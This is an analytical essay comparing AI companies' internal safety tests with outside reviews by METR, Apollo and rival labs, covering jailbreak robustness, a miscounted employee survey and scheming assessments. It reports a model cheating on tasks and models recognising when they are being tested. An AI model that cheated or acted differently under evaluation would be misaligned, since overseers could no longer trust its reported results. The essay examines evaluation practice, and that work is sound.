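OpenAI found that the Claude models matched or slightly beat its own o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to elicit made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models refused less often and made more false statements. Which behavior is safer depends on whether the user needs an answer or can look elsewhere.

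Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by providing drug recipes, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

The results for o4-mini differed most between the two companies. VentureBeat counted it among the reasoning models that resisted jailbreaks, yet in Anthropic's tests it was one of the models more likely to cooperate with misuse. The tests probably measured different things. A model may resist elaborate jailbreaks but comply with a direct harmful request that comes with a plausible excuse, so a developer that tested only for jailbreaks could honestly call it robust.

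OpenAI warned that the comparison was not exact. For one test, its red-teamers found conversations that broke OpenAI's own models, then replayed those conversations to Claude. They may have missed Claude's weaknesses, so the test probably favoured Claude. In another test, Claude appeared easier to jailbreak than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. An outside evaluator can therefore overstate a danger too, especially when it doesn't know the model well.

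OpenAI said that Anthropic's results for OpenAI's reasoning models confirmed its own internal findings, and that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its research priorities. The second statement doesn't show that OpenAI had measured those weaknesses or told customers how serious they were, since a company can work on a problem without doing either. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so the findings were about models it was already replacing.

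### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

Sometimes an outsider reviews the developer's tests without running its own. METR did this in 2025 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Attackers can train such a model further, so OpenAI tested how dangerous they could make it by training versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. In the model's system card, OpenAI concluded that even these versions did not reach the High level in its policy on severe risks.

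METR saw a draft of the research paper, a description of the training data and records of tests on an earlier model, o4-mini. It did not itself train or test gpt-oss. OpenAI argued that few organisations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to repeat such experiments. OpenAI also limited the scope of the review. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risks and be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

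METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. The table in METR (2025) lists eight as implemented, probably because METR considered one of the nine only partly addressed.

Some of the changes made the testing more rigorous. ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures, was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten human experts, so the result could determine whether a model counted as High. On METR's advice, OpenAI added training data that resembled this test, which gave the model a better chance of doing well. OpenAI also reran all its models on a corrected version, because the earlier one had overestimated their abilities. Both changes made the result more believable, although they pushed the score in opposite directions.

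METR recommended that OpenAI explain what results would lead it to rate a model High, and considered this recommendation only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. METR could help OpenAI improve the test, but without the thresholds it couldn't check whether the model had passed.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's account. Because it considered drafts confidential, OpenAI required one substantive cut, a passage comparing the draft paper with the published one. METR said the cut did not change its conclusions, but readers lost a way to see how OpenAI's explanation of its thresholds had developed during the review.

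### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Most of Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to work independently had become too easy to be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

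METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with Anthropic's employee survey. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. In the survey's title and introduction, Anthropic told employees that the results would help decide whether the model needed a higher safety level. Anthropic also questioned the five employees whose first answers suggested more risk, but not those whose answers suggested less. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed the five hard to change their minds, but had seen only summaries of those conversations.

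Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR, which had access to details of the follow-up, found that one of the five people in it had never directly answered the question. The correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing, but a reader of the public report could not have detected the mistake.

METR sent Anthropic its disagreements on 25 March and finished its review on 27 April. It wrote one version about the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would explain the missing answer and say that the survey had assumed only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. In the second version, METR dropped the two criticisms these changes would address but kept its objections to the survey's design. METR recommended reading the original version, which preserves a record of what had been wrong.

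METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report largely because of evidence the report did not contain. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible claim that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic without this evidence. Saying only that METR agreed would credit Anthropic's report with evidence from elsewhere. Much of that evidence also came too late to inform Anthropic's decision to release the model.

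METR also accepted the main conclusion of Anthropic's August report, despite its doubts about the early warning threshold.

### Apollo's assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6

System cards often report a developer's findings alongside an outside evaluator's, but the two may have tested for different things. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classified GPT-5.6 Sol as High in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, but not in its ability to improve AI. Apollo Research tested unreleased versions for deception, sabotage and "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. Its *Scheming research* reports no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models.

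OpenAI's risk levels don't cover scheming, so Apollo's finding does not confirm OpenAI's classification. The finding is also only a comparison with earlier models. If Apollo's tests missed the same behaviour in all the models, GPT-5.6 Sol would look no worse than the earlier ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that it suspected a test of its alignment in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. It may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have written down its suspicions less often. METR found that the same model cheated on tasks, but this does not contradict Apollo's result, since a model may cheat without scheming.

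Apollo's testing of Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in 2026 was less conclusive. Apollo received one early version on 24 January and another two days later. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by Igor Ivanov, Apollo said that the model recognised tests too often for Apollo to assess its alignment properly. Readers of the system card learned more from that admission than they would have from a report that the model behaved well in tests it had recognised.

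### Which way each side tends to err

A developer's incentives and an outsider's limitations push results in predictable directions.

| Who tests | Error in ability scores | Error in danger scores |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Too high, because it gains from an impressive model | Too low, because it gains from a model that seems safe |
| Outsider with little time or access | Too low, because it can't bring out the model's full ability | Too low, because it misses faults and dangerous abilities |

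Company tests tend to overstate a model's ability and outside tests tend to understate it, so the true figure may lie between them. This fits the o3 case, where the public model scored lower than OpenAI's headline figure, and the limits of Epoch's testing may have reduced the score it measured. Both kinds of test tend to understate danger, so two low danger scores can agree and still be wrong.

These tendencies have exceptions. The faulty version of ProtocolQA made models look more dangerous than they were, and so did the grader OpenAI used to test Claude. A rival developer may also gain from finding faults.

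A simple calculation shows how little a clean result from a weak test should reassure anyone. Suppose that, before the test, the chance that a model has a serious fault is p. The evaluator would find such a fault with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious fault. If a thorough evaluator who would find the fault 90% of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to about 2%. If an evaluator with a few days and black-box access, who would find it 10% of the time, finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 18%. Both can truthfully publish "we found no evidence of a serious fault". The evaluator's independence makes that statement more likely to be honest, but doesn't make the evaluator more likely to find a fault.

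An outsider that reuses the developer's tests adds even less, because it will probably miss the same faults. Different tests are more useful, even if they are no better. For example, Anthropic's finding about o4-mini came from a kind of request that OpenAI's jailbreak tests did not cover.

### Social harms that only one side reports

For many harms, company and outside results can't be compared because either the developer or outsiders publish almost nothing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored how much detail each gave about seven kinds of social impact, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough to understand the test properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.64.

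The table shows the average scores of industry developers' release reports and what outsiders contribute.

| Impact | Companies' average (0–3) | Outside coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.97 | Extensive |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.76 | Often the most thorough available |
| Worse performance for some groups | 0.70 | Often the most thorough available |
| Energy use and emissions | 0.59 | Limited by what developers disclose |
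| Financial cost | 0.51 | Limited by what developers disclose |
| Privacy | 0.30 | Limited by a lack of reliable methods |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.13 | Almost none |

Outsiders can measure a model's bias by sending it prompts, but they can't use prompts to find out how much electricity its training used or what the company paid the people who labelled its data. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned these workers. An outsider's independence is of little use here unless the company is required to disclose the figures.

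Scores differ widely between developers. Google averaged 1.30 across the seven categories, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. Meta scored 2.75 for environmental reporting, while Anthropic and Mistral scored zero. Environmental reporting across the industry fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so many companies stopped providing information they had been able to provide. One developer told the researchers that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulation. The researchers interviewed only ten people, so these remarks illustrate possible motives but not how common they are.

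The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates the difference between developers and outsiders. The researchers searched for outside papers by kind of harm and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A published paper about bias will almost always describe how it measured bias. A developer's report covers the whole model, and it received a zero for every harm it left out. The scores also measure how detailed the description is, not how good the test is, so a carefully described but poor test could get a 3.

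Outside evaluations have limitations too. They mostly cover popular American models, followed by Chinese ones, and pay much less attention to models from elsewhere. Reuel and colleagues left out developers' joint work with AISI, METR and Apollo because it concerned other risks. Some members of their coalition disclosed that they had helped build or evaluate models in the study.

### What the comparisons can prove

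We can't tell from these cases how often developers' results are wrong, because they aren't a random sample. OpenAI and Anthropic invited METR and Apollo to do most of the assessments of danger, and chose each other for the exchange of tests. Both companies could also have blocked METR from publishing its reviews, and any blocked review would be missing from this comparison.

News coverage exaggerates how often company and outside results differ. Reporters cover an outside score that is less than half the company's figure, but rarely one that matches it. Epoch and Artificial Analysis test many models that never lead to a dispute, so the o3 case is less typical than its coverage suggests.

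Epoch's uninvited test produced the sharpest disagreement, while the invited reviews mostly accepted the developer's main conclusion. There are too few cases to tell whether this is because invited evaluators are too gentle or because the subjects differed. Epoch was measuring ability, where errors tend to make company and outside results diverge, while the invited evaluators were mostly assessing danger, where errors tend to skew both results in the same direction. The invited evaluators may also have agreed because the developers were right.

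The specific mistakes are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how typical the cases are. METR found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, and it helped OpenAI strengthen a test before OpenAI released a model that could not be recalled afterwards. METR could do both without reaching a different verdict from the developer, but it needed access to material that the public could not see.

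To measure how reliable company results are, an outside group would have to choose a sample of published claims before knowing which ones looked doubtful. It would then test the same version of each model twice, first with the developer's settings and then with its own, and publish every result, including those that matched the developer's. The first test would show whether the developer had reported its result correctly, and the second would show how much that result depended on the developer's settings.
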